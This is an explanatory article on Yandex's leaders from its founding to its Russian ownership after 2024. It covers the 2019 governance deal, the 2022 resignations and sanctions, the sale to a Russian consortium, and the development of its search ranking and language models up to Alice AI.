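# Who has led Yandex, from its founders to its Russian management after 2024, and how they shaped its AI

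## The founders and how Yandex was governed until 2021

Yandex is a Russian technology company based in Moscow. It runs the country's largest ride-hailing service and its largest search engine, which handles an estimated 72% of Russian searches. It also sells advertising, cloud computing, music and film streaming, and food delivery, and operates an online marketplace. Its AI work includes a family of large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language) and Alice AI, the assistant built on them. Advertising paid for most of this for two decades, but Yandex reported in its 2020 annual filing that its other businesses brought in 42% of revenue that year, up from 20% in 2018. Yandex's shares trade on the Moscow Exchange, although some reference works wrongly call the company privately held. Yandex (2025) put the freely traded portion at 29.8%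 in July 2025.

### Two companies with one name

Until 2024 the name Yandex covered two companies, and the meaning of almost every job title in its history depends on which company held the post. Yandex LLC, formed in 2000, is the main Russian operating company. Its head is the general director, who represents the company under Russian law and can sign for it. In 2007 Yandex N.V., a Dutch company registered at Schiphol near Amsterdam, replaced an earlier parent company in Cyprus as the parent of the group. Investors bought shares in Yandex N.V., and its board and chief executive directed the whole group, including the businesses outside Russia. In 2024 Yandex N.V. sold the Russian business and took the name Nebius Group.

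From 2017, one person was the legal head of "Yandex" in Moscow while another ran the group that had appointed her. News reports often got this wrong.

### From Almaty to Nasdaq

Arkady Volozh and Ilya Segalovich, both born in 1964, were friends at the Republican School of Physics and Mathematics in Almaty, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Both then studied in Moscow, where Volozh took applied mathematics at the oil and gas university and Segalovich took geophysics. Volozh worked at a state pipeline research institute, started a small business importing personal computers from Austria, and in 1989 co-founded CompTek, which grew into one of Russia's largest distributors of telecoms and network equipment. He also began working on search software that year. In 1990 he set up a company, Arkadia, to develop it and brought in Segalovich, who led the programmers.

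Volozh and Segalovich wrote search software that took account of the different forms of Russian words. A Russian noun changes its ending with its role in the sentence, so *kniga* ("book") also appears as *knigi*, *knige* and *knigu*. A program that looks only for the exact letters typed will miss many relevant passages. In 1993 they named the software Yandex, for "Yet Another iNDEXer", at Segalovich's suggestion. The first letter of the Russian spelling, Я, is also the Russian word for "I". Arkadia became part of CompTek, where Segalovich headed the retrieval systems department until 2000.

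They presented the yandex.ru search engine at the Softool exhibition in Moscow on 23 September 1997, and advertising tied to search queries followed a year later. In 2000 Yandex became a separate company. Volozh left the top job at CompTek to become Yandex's chief executive, and the investment firm Baring Vostok paid $5.28 million for 35.72% of the company, valuing it at about $15 million. Yandex made its first profit in 2003. On 24 May 2011 Yandex N.V. listed on Nasdaq and raised $1.3 billion.

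Lists of the founders often include a third man, Arkady Borkovsky, but he does not appear among the people who ran the company or bargained over it in the years described below.

Volozh handled the business and its strategy. Segalovich was chief technology officer and a director from 2000. They shared some work: when Yandex ran short of programmers in the mid-2000s, both men tried to set up a university department and failed. Volozh's former academic adviser, Ilya Muchnik, suggested that they train people inside the company, and the Yandex School of Data Analysis opened in 2007. The name Segalovich chose in 1993 described the product as one more indexer. By the annual report for 2020, with Volozh as chief executive, Yandex had a broader goal that could also cover taxis, which was to help people and businesses "better navigate the online and offline world".

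Segalovich died in London on 27 July 2013, aged 48, of complications from stomach cancer. He owned about 2.5% of Yandex. His death left Volozh as the only founder leading the company. Yandex later set up a scholarship in Segalovich's name, and an award for young researchers in machine learning, information search and related fields.

### The managers below Volozh

Two people in the next layer of management came to matter most. One was Elena Bunina, a mathematician who taught algebra at Moscow State University. She came to Yandex in 2007 to work on the new School of Data Analysis, which planned for 30 students in its first year but enrolled 80, of whom 36 finished. She ran the company's academic programmes and then, from 2011, its personnel department. In December 2017 she succeeded Alexander Shulgin as general director of Yandex LLC, and she held the post until the spring of 2022 (Interfax,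 *Artem Savinovsky appointed general director of Yandex Russian operating subsidiary*, 2022).

Tigran Khudaverdyan, a physics graduate born in Yerevan, joined Yandex as a project manager in April 2006. He led the navigation app and the launch of the Yandex browser in 2012, moved to the taxi business in 2015, and became chief executive of the ride-hailing and food delivery venture that Yandex formed with Uber. In May 2019 the group created the post of deputy chief executive for him, and he joined the board of Yandex N.V. as an executive director. Yandex (2019) said in the announcement that Volozh would continue as chief executive, "as he has done since the Company's formation".

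| Company | Post | Holder at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex N.V. | Chief executive of the group | Arkady Volozh |
| Yandex N.V. | Deputy chief executive and executive director | Tigran Khudaverdyan |
| Yandex LLC | General director | Elena Bunina |

Neither Bunina nor Khudaverdyan, then, was "CEO of Yandex" as readers outside Russia understand the phrase. Bunina often has that title in English because translators render "general director" as "CEO". In March 2022, Interfax's *Khudaverdyan appointed CEO of Yandex LLC* wrongly described Khudaverdyan as already chief executive of the whole group.

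### A state bank's veto and a demand for keys

The Russian state did not own Yandex. From 2009 its formal power over the company came from a single "golden share" in the Dutch parent, held by Sberbank, the state-owned savings bank. A golden share gives its holder veto rights disproportionate to its value. Yandex's, which it called the Priority Share, gave Sberbank a say over who could build up a large stake.

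Sberbank's veto became increasingly awkward as the bank began to compete with Yandex. Sberbank became a partner in the Yandex.Market shopping business in 2018 and sold its stake back in 2020 for 42 billion roubles, meanwhile building up rival services. In its annual report for 2020, Yandex named Sberbank among its principal competitors, along with Google and Facebook.

The state could also use ordinary law, and a dispute in June 2019 shows how it and Yandex dealt with each other. Russian law puts services that carry users' messages on a register of "organisers of information distribution". If they encrypt the messages, they must give the security services the information needed to decode them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Federal Security Service (FSB) sends a signed written demand by registered mail, and the company supplies the information on a disk or by remote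 access. No court reviews the demand. A service that ignores it can be blocked in Russia.

In early June 2019, the Russian news outlet RBC reported that the FSB had asked for the encryption keys to Yandex's mail and file-storage services. The keys would let the agency easily read people's communications, according to *Russia's Yandex Pushes Back Against Pressure to Share Encryption Keys* (2019), a Reuters report carried by The Moscow Times. Meduza's *Russian tech giant facing FSB requests for its encryption keys* (2019) reported that the FSB had asked more than once and Yandex had not complied. The agency had given Yandex ten days to hand over the keys.

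Yandex did not dispute that the FSB could demand information, but it argued that the law required less than handing over the keys and that the police could do their work without breaching users' privacy. The difference matters because a key to a mail service may expose everyone who uses it, whereas decoding information for particular messages exposes the people who sent and received them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian internet giant Yandex takes rare stand against state snooping* called even this limited resistance highly unusual in Russia.

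Part of the government then took the company's side. On 6 June, Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov called Yandex "very important for the national and even global economy" and said the government would do its best to protect it (*Russian Government Vows to Protect Yandex Against FSB Pressure*, The Moscow Times, 2019). The same day, Alexander Zharov, head of the communications regulator Roskomnadzor, told TASS (2019) that the FSB had sent him no complaint. He inferred that the two sides had "found an acceptable solution" and praised their cooperation.

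Zharov did not say what the solution was, and he inferred that there was one from the absence of a complaint. The FSB may have accepted a refusal by Yandex, or the two may have reached a compromise that gave the FSB most of what it wanted. His words fit both explanations equally well, and users of the mail service could not tell which was true. Yandex could still say publicly that it would not surrender the keys, and the FSB had not conceded any point of law.

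### The restructuring of November 2019

The larger bargain was over ownership. In mid-2019 a bill in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, proposed to limit foreign holdings in "significant" internet companies to 20%. This threatened the whole structure of Yandex, a Dutch company listed in New York, and its share price moved with the bill's prospects. A later version raised the limit to 49%, which would have left the existing shareholders in place, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*.

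Volozh said that talks about a new structure had gone on for more than a year (Cordell, 2019). Sources told the newspaper Vedomosti that Yandex had negotiated the details with President Putin's administration and that the Kremlin had approved them, according to Meduza's *So we aren’t shaken* (2019). The board announced the plan on 18 November and called a shareholder vote on it in Yandex's *Form 6-K* (2019). Shareholders approved the plan on 20 December. The Duma bill was also withdrawn in November. That timing is what one would expect from an exchange, but it does not prove there was one.

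The plan centred on a new body, the Public Interest Foundation, registered in a special administrative region in Kaliningrad. It has no owners, and Yandex pays its costs. The foundation received Sberbank's golden share, with stronger powers, and a 0.001% stake in Yandex LLC, worth 166 roubles on paper.

Eleven directors govern the Foundation. Five Russian universities name one each: Moscow State, Saint Petersburg State, the Higher School of Economics, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, and ITMO. Three more come from the employers' union RSPP, the Skolkovo management school, and the development fund of Moscow's School No. 57, where Bunina had been a pupil and a teacher. The last three seats go to Yandex's managers. Volozh, Khudaverdyan and Bunina were the first to hold them.

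Yandex set out the Foundation's powers in its filing for 2020. Over Yandex N.V. they were these:

- It could refuse to let any person or group acting together build up 10% or more of the shares or votes, even if the board had agreed.
- It could refuse a sale of all or nearly all of the group's assets, including Yandex LLC.
- It nominated two of the twelve directors, and shareholders could reject its candidates only by a two-thirds majority.

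The two "designated directors" could also veto the nomination of candidates for four other board seats. They sat with the chief executive on a three-member Public Interest Committee, whose decisions had to be unanimous. The board needed this committee's view before it could give foreigners direct access to Russian users' personal data, change its rules for protecting such data, sign an agreement concerning Russia with a foreign state, or transfer important intellectual property. The committee could block these actions but could not order the board to act. To override a refusal, the board needed eight votes and the consent of either both designated directors or the Foundation.

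The Foundation's most drastic power was to replace the general director of Yandex LLC, the Russian company, without the consent of Yandex N.V. It could do this if Yandex broke the new governance rules, for instance by dismissing the committee, and did not fix the breach after being given notice. It could also do so in a "Special Situation" involving Russia's national security. The replacement was to be temporary and had to come from a list approved in advance. An outside body could therefore fill Bunina's post in an emergency, but not Volozh's, and whoever held her post would control the company that contained the Russian business.

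Under the Public Interest Foundation's *Charter*, in the draft that shareholders received, a finding that Yandex had broken the governance rules required the votes of all five university directors and one other vote. A finding on national security required all five and two others. Any one university director could therefore block either finding. The managers could not, because the universities could reach both thresholds with votes from the outside institutions, and if the managers stayed away, a second meeting could go ahead without them. All five universities are federal state institutions, and each could replace its director by sending a notice.

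### What Volozh kept

Volozh was still the most powerful person in the company. His Class B shares carried ten votes each, and in February 2021 he controlled 45.48% of the votes with roughly 9% of the shares, based on the share counts that Yandex (2020) published for its October 2020 meeting. He began a new four-year term on the board in October 2020. As chief executive, he chose the other two managers on the Foundation's board, and because he sat on the Public Interest Committee, it could approve nothing without him.

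In return, he agreed not to sell 95% of his Class B shares for two years. He also agreed that if he died, his family trust could keep the shares' extra votes for two years but would have to vote with the board.

A less noticed clause also protected Volozh. If Russian citizens and state bodies ever held less than a majority of the votes in Yandex N.V., the managers would lose one of their three seats at the Public Interest Foundation and the Higher School of Economics would gain one. Volozh had lived in Israel since 2014 and had held a Maltese passport since 2016, and his trust was governed by Cayman Islands law, but the Foundation's draft charter treated the trust as Russian-controlled "at all times". Without his votes, a Russian majority would have been very hard to assemble.

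### Protection or control

John Boynton, the board's chairman, called the governance changes "good for Yandex and good for our shareholders" in Yandex's press release announcing them, and said they balanced the authorities' concerns against the interests of shareholders, staff and users. Investors mostly agreed. The brokerage BCS Global Markets, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Markets react positively to Yandex' change of governance rules*, judged that the plan met the state's stated concerns, kept the ownership structure and did little harm to minority shareholders. That assessment is fair when the plan is compared with a 20% limit on foreign ownership.

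The political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya thought the relief would not last. In *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile* (2019), she wrote that the deal gave the state greater control and left Yandex open to later attempts to take more. In *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty also treated the plan as a response to Kremlin pressure.

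The company's disclosures to American investors support both of her claims. No document defined a "Special Situation". Yandex told shareholders that its understanding of the term came from "discussions with the relevant authorities", and that seven Foundation directors might read national security more broadly than it expected. The bargain did not stop new bills either. In December 2020, a year after the shareholders' vote, deputies received a draft law to limit foreign ownership of online video services to 20%, which could have forced Yandex to restructure its film service, KinoPoisk.

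The Foundation's emergency power remained an unused threat, and Volozh still had his votes and his post at the end of 2021. But the arrangement had a consequence abroad that the 2019 debate missed. When the European Union sanctioned Volozh in June 2022, one of its stated reasons was that the Russian state could veto the sale of Yandex's intellectual property and the transfer of its users' data. Formally, that veto belonged to a committee on which Volozh had a seat.

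## How the leaders left and the company was sold, 2022 to 2024

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex N.V.'s shares four days later, but the leaders' troubles began with five news headlines on the Yandex home page. By early June, Khudaverdyan, Bunina and Volozh had all left their posts. Yandex N.V. finished selling the Russian business in July 2024.

### The five headlines

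Yandex.News collected articles from other outlets, grouped them into stories and put the top five on the home page. In its early years it drew on about 6,000 sources. On 1 March 2022 Lev Gershenzon, a former head of the service, wrote on Facebook that at least 30 million Russians were looking at a page that didn't mention the war. He addressed Bunina and Khudaverdyan by name and told them that no Russian law stopped them from putting an article by Novaya Gazeta, an independent newspaper, among the top stories.

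Yandex answered such criticism by saying that an algorithm chose the headlines. The algorithm took account of how many articles covered a story, how quickly new ones appeared and how much they interested readers. It used only registered media because a Russian law passed in 2016 makes news aggregators liable for what they carry from unregistered outlets. DFRLab, an American group that studies disinformation, described the result as a chilling effect in *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022), saying that Yandex dropped blogs and foreign media and began to favour state-approved outlets.

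In *Toxic assets*, an investigation for Meduza, Reiter (2022) reported that for several years the top five had come from a list of only 15 outlets. Former employees named 13 of them, including the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, the state broadcaster RT, and private newspapers such as Kommersant. The law does not explain why Novaya Gazeta and the radio station Ekho Moskvy were not on the list, since both were registered in Russia. Other media also cited them often.

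According to Reiter's sources, Yandex and the presidential administration bargained over the list of outlets for years. Officials first visited Yandex in 2008, after Russia's war with Georgia, and asked it to use only approved sources and give them access to its home page "in the event of war". Yandex put them off. In 2015 they wanted a list of three to five outlets. Yandex took the 50 most-cited outlets and picked 15, some from below the top 20 because officials liked them. It insisted on including RBC, which the officials thought disloyal, and again refused them direct access to the page. It began using the list when the aggregator law came in.

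Both accounts can be true, since an algorithm can rank stories and still choose from only 15 outlets. When Meduza asked about the list, Yandex described the ranking and the law, which did not answer the question. Reiter relies on testimony, most of it anonymous, but the sources include a person who helped compile the list and another close to the presidential administration. Their testimony also fits what readers saw. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *ASD Launches Yandex Dashboard Tracking Russian-Language Propaganda* found that about 40% of the articles in Yandex's aggregator between 16 May and 2 June came from state-owned sources, and many of the others came from outlets whose owners were close to Putin.

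### Why Yandex sold the news service

After Gershenzon's post, employees at a weekly staff meeting asked the managers to take the news off the home page. Five people who were there told Reiter how the managers answered. Bunina said that removing it would bring "10 minutes of glory", after which Yandex would be gone and nothing else in the world would have changed. Khudaverdyan said he would not exchange everyone's livelihood for a minute of glory. Senior managers feared that the state would nationalise the company, and the source close to the administration confirmed that this was possible. Meanwhile, the audience grew from an average of 8.9 million visitors a day in January to 14 million in March.

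On 28 April Yandex announced that it would sell the news service to VK, the owner of Russia's largest social network, along with Zen, which recommended blogs and articles to readers. VK's chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, was the son of Putin's first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko, who, according to sources at Yandex and in the administration, supervised the news on Yandex's page. Zen had also caused friction. Three people told Reiter that a body linked to the Moscow city government had been asking Yandex to remove "fake news" from blogs on Zen, though the body's current and former heads denied knowing of any such request.

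Yandex said that talks about the sale had begun in late 2021 and that it wanted to put its money into other services. But sources close to the leadership of both companies told Reiter that nobody had discussed a sale before the war, and one Yandex manager spoke of getting rid of "toxic assets". The Moscow Times' *Turmoil at ‘Russia’s Google’ Amid Sanctions, War and Censorship* reported that the Kremlin had at first blocked the deal, which Yandex denied. The companies signed binding terms in August 2022 and completed the sale in September. By then, two of Yandex's leaders had left because of the headlines.

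### Khudaverdyan, Bunina and Volozh leave

On 15 March Yandex announced that Khudaverdyan would take over from Bunina as general director of Yandex LLC while keeping his post in the Dutch parent. The European Union put him on its sanctions list the same day, which froze his assets in the EU and barred him from travelling there. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/427* (2022) gave these reasons:

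- Yandex's former head of news had accused it of being a "key element in hiding information" about the war.
- Yandex had been warning Russians who searched for news about Ukraine that information on the internet might be unreliable.
- Khudaverdyan had attended a meeting of business leaders with Putin on the day of the invasion, which in the Council's view placed him in the president's inner circle.
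- He was a leading businessman in sectors that provided the Russian government with substantial revenue.

The first reason came from Gershenzon's post. He told Meduza that he had meant the post as a call to action, but that it now looked like an accusation.

Khudaverdyan resigned on 16 March as deputy chief executive and from the board of Yandex N.V., and the plan for him to replace Bunina lapsed. Yandex attributed his resignation to the EU sanctions on him, and nothing in the record suggests another reason. In June he sued to have the sanctions lifted, calling them "discriminatory and disproportionate", according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-Yandex Head Takes EU to Court Over Sanctions* (2022). He remained on the list after the EU General Court ruled in that case on 6 September 2023. Lursoft's *Tigran Oganesovich KHUDAVERDYAN*, an entry in a Latvian sanctions database, still listed him on 23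 August 2025. His EU listing is uncertain after that date because the court ruled on a second challenge, to his continued listing, on 10 September 2025. British sanctions on him were also in force in March 2025.

Bunina was now to stay as general director until 15 April, according to Interfax's *Yandex executive director to resign upon imposition of EU personal sanctions*. She left on 2 April and went to Israel. In a letter to staff, reported by the Russian business outlet The Bell, she wrote that she could not live in a country at war with its neighbours. The war explains why she left the country, and probably why she went two weeks early, but not why Yandex had already planned to replace her. Artem Savinovsky succeeded her.

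The EU sanctioned Volozh next, on 3 June, as the head of a company that promoted state media and paid large taxes to the Russian state. It also cited the veto over data and intellectual property that Yandex had accepted in 2019. He called the decision "misguided" and resigned the same day as chief executive and from the board. The sanctions put the company at risk because an EU asset freeze can extend to a business that a sanctioned person controls, and Volozh had been both its chief executive and its most powerful shareholder. The United States and Britain never sanctioned him.

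He said goodbye to staff only at the end of December. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, he wrote that he had not managed the Russian business "for a long time" and would advise four start-ups that could develop outside Yandex. He called Yandex his life's work and did not mention the war.

Many other employees also left. Reiter's sources said that 3,000 or 5,000 of about 18,000 employees had left Russia by May 2022, and that some had since returned. Andrey Styskin, who ran search, advertising and cloud services, took three months' leave in April, and two sources said he did not plan to come back. Roman Chernin, the head of maps and navigation, moved to Israel and handed over his Russian projects. Two years later he was a senior manager at Volozh's new company.

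### Volozh on the war

In August 2023, nearly 18 months into the war, Volozh gave The Bell a statement in which he called the invasion "barbaric" and said he was "categorically against it". Critics had taken his silence as consent, and earlier that summer journalists had noticed that his personal website described him as a "Kazakhstan-born Israeli tech entrepreneur". The Moscow Times' *Arkady Volozh's Second Act* quotes him as saying, "There were reasons to stay silent during this long process," and reports his explanation that he had been helping engineers to leave Russia. He later added that he had needed to get 1,000 employees out first.

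This is a reasonable defence of the delay, because the people he was moving and the company they worked for were exposed to the Russian authorities. He also spoke while those authorities could still have blocked the sale of the business. His defence does not cover the years before 2022, which are Gershenzon's main concern. Gershenzon told The Moscow Times he was glad Volozh was not working on the Russian war, but he thought Volozh's success abroad proved that nothing had prevented him from building such a company earlier, without the compromises he made in Russia.

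The EU removed Volozh from its sanctions list in March 2024, less than a week after Yandex N.V.'s shareholders approved the sale of all the company's assets in Russia. The published decision gave no reason, according to Interfax's *EU removes former Yandex CEO Volozh from sanctions list*.

### From a plan to a buyer

The reasons for a split had been growing since the first weeks of the war. The parent's auditor had quit over compliance concerns. Yandex had trouble buying computer equipment abroad after the EU sanctioned Khudaverdyan, even though Yandex itself was not sanctioned. In late April 2022 its data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland lost its outside power supply and ran on diesel generators. One senior manager told Reiter that obeying Russia's rules would put the whole company on Western sanctions lists, while disobeying would lead the Russian authorities to "cut off our oxygen".

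The board of Yandex N.V. formed a committee in July 2022 to look for a way out, and announced in November that it was considering a restructuring. Gordon (2022), in *‘Russia’s Google’ wants to sell its Russian businesses and flee the country*, summarised the plan that newspapers had uncovered. A Russian buyer would take search, ride-hailing and online shopping, and Yandex N.V. would take newer technologies such as self-driving cars and cloud computing abroad.

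Dividing Yandex needed the Kremlin's consent. Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister who had known Putin since the 1990s and headed the state audit office until that November, reportedly obtained it. The Bell reported that he and Putin had agreed on how to divide the company and that Kudrin would head a new management structure there. He joined Yandex as an adviser in December. The reports of his agreement with Putin rest on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how much of the final division was his work.

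The sale took another year to arrange. Yandex N.V.'s *Shareholder Circular* (2024) says the board considered options including moving the parent company to Russia, merging with a Russian partner and handing control to the local managers. Its advisers first looked for a buyer for a controlling stake. In September 2023 they began new talks about selling the whole Russian business.

The circular attributes the change to the "evolving geopolitical environment", which seems to refer to events that summer. In July the Russian state took over the local businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg while both were trying to sell them. In August a new law allowed it to end foreign control of important Russian companies. A minority stake in Yandex would have been worth little if the state could suspend the holder's rights. Yandex N.V. warned its shareholders that it might lose the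 business in a similar way if they rejected the sale.

### The price and how the buyers paid it

The two sides signed the agreement on 4 February 2024 for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. Russia required sellers from "unfriendly" countries, which included the Netherlands, to accept at least 50% less than an approved appraiser's valuation. A government commission had to approve each sale unanimously, and its members came from the presidential administration, the economy and finance ministries and the central bank. Putin also had to consent to the transfer of Yandex's bank.

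Cordell gave the "fair value" before the discount as 918 billion roubles, or $10.2 billion. But in the circular, that figure is the average stock-market value of the whole group over the previous three months, including the businesses that were not for sale. If the discount was exactly 50%, the appraisal of the Russian business alone must have been about 950 billion roubles. The market price was low compared with November 2021, before the invasion, when investors valued the whole group at about $30 billion.

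The buyers paid Yandex N.V., the Dutch seller, partly in cash and partly in its own shares. They first acquired those shares from investors who held them through Russia's securities depositories, offering cash or shares in the new Russian parent, IPJSC Yandex. This reduced the cash they needed for the purchase and moved many Russian investors from the Dutch company into the Russian one. They paid the cash portion in Chinese yuan, outside Russia. This was a valuable concession, because Russia usually required foreign sellers to accept roubles inside the country, often in blocked accounts.

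The Public Interest Foundation, which had held a veto over such a sale since 2019, also had to agree. Shareholders approved the terms on 7 March 2024. The sale then went through in two stages:

1. On 17 May 2024 Yandex N.V. sold about 68% of IPJSC Yandex to the buyers.
2. On 15 July 2024 it sold them the rest.

Yandex's parent company received a total of $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares, about 45% of the number outstanding in February, according to Interfax's *Nebius forms team of senior managers under CEO Volozh* (2024). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Parent Company Fully Divests from Russia* (2024) gave $2.8 billion as the price of the last 28% alone, which does not fit the terms in the circular. Morgan Lewis's *YNV Announces Completion of the Divestment of its Russia-Based Businesses* (2024) called the sale the largest Western exit from Russia to that date. The law firm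 had acted for the seller, but many other companies did worse. The software company Softline, for example, sold its Russian business to its founder for $1.

### What each side received

IPJSC Yandex took more than 95% of the group's revenue and about 95% of both its assets and its workforce of more than 26,000. It kept the search engine, advertising, ride-hailing, the marketplace, the voice assistant Alice and the Yandex name. It also kept the group's existing intellectual property, which Yandex N.V. could use only under temporary licences during 2024.

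Yandex N.V. kept about 1,300 people, many of whom had left Russia since the invasion, and the data centre at Mäntsälä. It also had four young businesses:

- Nebius AI rented out computing power for artificial intelligence.
- Toloka AI supplied data for training and testing AI models.
- Avride developed self-driving cars and delivery robots.
- TripleTen taught technology skills online.

The Russian company kept its own cloud and self-driving units, so the sale did not cleanly separate old technology from new. Yandex N.V. promised not to compete with the Russian businesses or hire their staff for five years. According to the circular, the Nebius AI team had more than 400 people, some of whom had built language models at Yandex. They could use their experience but had to write new software.

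Volozh returned as chief executive when the sale closed, and the company became Nebius Group. It then signed contracts worth up to $19.4 billion with Microsoft and $27 billion with Meta. By May 2026, its stock-market value was about $50 billion, well above that of the whole of Yandex before the war.

### The first owners of Consortium.First

The buyer was Consortium.First, a closed-end investment fund whose investors each held a fixed share. The circular lists them:

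| Investor in the fund | Who was behind it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FMP | Senior managers of Yandex's Russian business | 35% |
| Infinity Management | Alexander Chachava, a venture capitalist | 25% |
| Argonaut | The oil company Lukoil | 15% |
| IT.Elaboration | Pavel Prass, owner of a company that keeps records and assets for investment funds | 15% |
| Meridian-Servis | Alexander Ryazanov, a former deputy head of Gazprom | 10% |

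The circular's figure of 35% for the managers' share of the fund is better than the 25% given in some reports, including CNews' *Новый акционер «Яндекса» не продержался и двух лет* (2026), because it comes from the seller and the other four shares add up to 65%. The managers' share of Yandex itself was smaller, because the fund did not own the whole company. According to Yandex's *Shareholder Structure* (2024), the principal shareholders held 81% that August, so 35% of the fund came to at most about 28% of Yandex. Up to 50 managers were to divide this, with none receiving more than 5% of the company.

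Their influence also came from the Managers' Fund, a separate body that received two special shares in IPJSC Yandex. The Public Interest Foundation received another, and nobody may own more than 10% of the ordinary shares without its consent, according to Yandex's annual report to investors, *Отчет эмитента эмиссионных ценных бумаг* (2025). The Foundation thus kept its veto over large shareholders after the move from the Netherlands to Russia.

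Apart from Lukoil, the outside investors were individuals who bought through special-purpose companies, so they could have been holding their shares for someone else. Yandex N.V. hired an international investigations firm to check the buyers, and the contract required a guarantee that each was acting for itself and not as an agent. The buyers also had to state that, as far as they knew, nobody had already arranged to pass the shares on. But these assurances depended on the buyers' honesty, and loans raised in Russia covered a substantial part of the cash, so the list of owners does not show whose money paid for Yandex.

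The contract barred the investors from selling until May 2025, a year after the first stage. On 26 May that year, a company in which the billionaire Vladimir Potanin had an interest took over Ryazanov's Meridian-Servis. Reuters reported that Potanin had acquired 9.95% of Yandex through his companies. He could not have joined the consortium in 2024, because the United States and Britain had sanctioned him in 2022 and the terms excluded sanctioned investors. The timing would fit either Ryazanov holding the stake for a later buyer or an investor buying at half price and selling as soon as he was allowed to.

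## How Yandex's AI developed from search ranking to Alice AI

When investors bought Yandex in 2024, the company had been using machine learning in its main product, the search engine, for 15 years. Some language-model engineers left in the split, but Yandex built its later models on that earlier work, especially on search.

### Ranking pages with decision trees

In November 2009, while Segalovich was technology chief, Yandex began ranking its search results with its own method, MatrixNet. People rated how well sample pages answered sample queries. MatrixNet then produced a formula that predicted those ratings from features such as where the query's words appear on a page and how many sites link to it.

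The formula is a sum of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests, for example whether the query appears in the title, and each combination of answers raises or lowers the page's score a little. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x)

Here x is the list of features, F_m is the score after m trees, h_m is the newest tree and η is a small fraction that limits each tree's influence. Suppose the raters gave a page 0.8 and the trees so far give it 0.5. With η at 0.1, a tree that predicted the error of 0.3 exactly would add 0.03 and leave an error of 0.27 for the next tree. Twenty such trees would bring the error below 0.04. Statisticians call this method gradient boosting. It let Yandex use hundreds of features with less risk that the formula would fit the rated examples but fail on everything else.

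Only Yandex and a few outside users, such as the physics laboratory CERN, used MatrixNet. In July 2017 Yandex published a successor, CatBoost, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software. The name is short for "categorical boosting" and refers to a problem with features that are names rather than numbers. For example, a music service might use a listener's city to predict whether they will finish a song. A common method replaces the city with the share of its listeners who finished. If the data contain only one listener from Omsk, that share just records whether that listener finished, which is what the model should be predicting. CatBoost avoids this by putting the examples in a random order and calculating each share only from earlier ones.

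### Matching queries to pages by meaning

MatrixNet's boosted trees can only combine the features that engineers give them. In November 2016 Yandex added a feature that compared the meaning of a query with that of a page's title, which counting words could not do. A person who searches for "film about a man who grew potatoes on another planet" wants *The Martian*, but a good page about the film may contain few of those words. A neural network called Palekh turned the query and the title into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists became the new feature. Yandex trained Palekh on past searches so that queries and titles that belonged together got similar lists.

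Neural networks need more computing power than word matching, so Yandex applied Palekh only to pages that less demanding methods had already placed near the top. In August 2017, an update called Korolyov extended the comparison from titles to whole pages.

Yandex still works this way when it chooses text for training language models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina, Volotova and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Yandex's newest open model, describes a series of filters for web pages that begins with a small network of the same type as Palekh and ends with a model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Running the large model over every page would have taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time. In the search for pages rich in facts, filters that needed less computation reduced what the large model had to check to about 5% of the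 collection, while keeping roughly 95% of the relevant pages.

### Alice and the first language models

Yandex launched Alice on 10 October 2017 and put it in a smart speaker, the Yandex Station, the following year. The early assistant sorted most requests into prepared scenarios, such as weather, routes or ordering a taxi, and used a neural network for small talk. This made common tasks dependable, but staff had to build each new skill separately.

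Large language models offered a way around that limit, because one model can attempt any request that a user can put into words. By 2021, Yandex was using its first family of these models, YaLM, in search and Alice. In June 2022, the month Volozh resigned, Yandex published the largest, the 100-billion-parameter YaLM-100B, under the Apache 2.0 open-source license. According to immers.cloud, a company that rents out graphics processors, training took 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 cards.

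YandexGPT followed in May 2023. At first it was a mode within Alice that users opened by saying "Alice, let's get creative!" Yandex suggested using it for letters, trips and gift ideas, but warned that it could make factual errors. YandexGPT 3 brought a bigger change in April 2024, when Yandex described Alice as "fully powered by a large language model" and put its monthly audience at 66 million people. YandexGPT 4, released in October 2024, came in a stronger Pro version and a lighter Lite version. It could take in about 60 pages of text, four times as much as before, and Yandex aimed it at companies that wanted to sort emails or analyse résumés.

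With the fifth generation, in 2025, Yandex again let outsiders download a model. According to *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite*, the model has 8 billion parameters, and Yandex trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The licence was much more restrictive than YaLM's. It covered use up to 10 million output tokens a month, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). If each answer takes 500 tokens, that allows 20,000 answers a month, which is enough for a trial but not for a busy service.

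Yandex kept the Pro version for its own products and cloud customers. It gave Alice a reasoning mode for working through problems in steps, and a separate model let the assistant interpret photographs. www1.ru's *«Alice» has become even smarter* (2025) reported that these features required a paid subscription. Yandex released YandexGPT 5.1 Pro to business customers that August.

### Alice AI

On 28 October 2025 Yandex named both its assistant and a new model family Alice AI. The family had a language model (Alice AI LLM), an image generator (Art) and a model that interprets images (VLM). In *Alice, what's new?* (2025), Yandex also promised agents, which carry out tasks for the user, and wearable devices for dictating notes and reminders.

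Alice AI LLM is much larger than YandexGPT 5 Lite, and Yandex has not released its weights. In May 2026 the company added Alice AI LLM Flash, a cheaper model for processing texts and documents, tasks that make up about 60% of business requests to its models. Flash is five times cheaper than Western models according to the headline of www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026), but the article itself compares its cost with "previous solutions".

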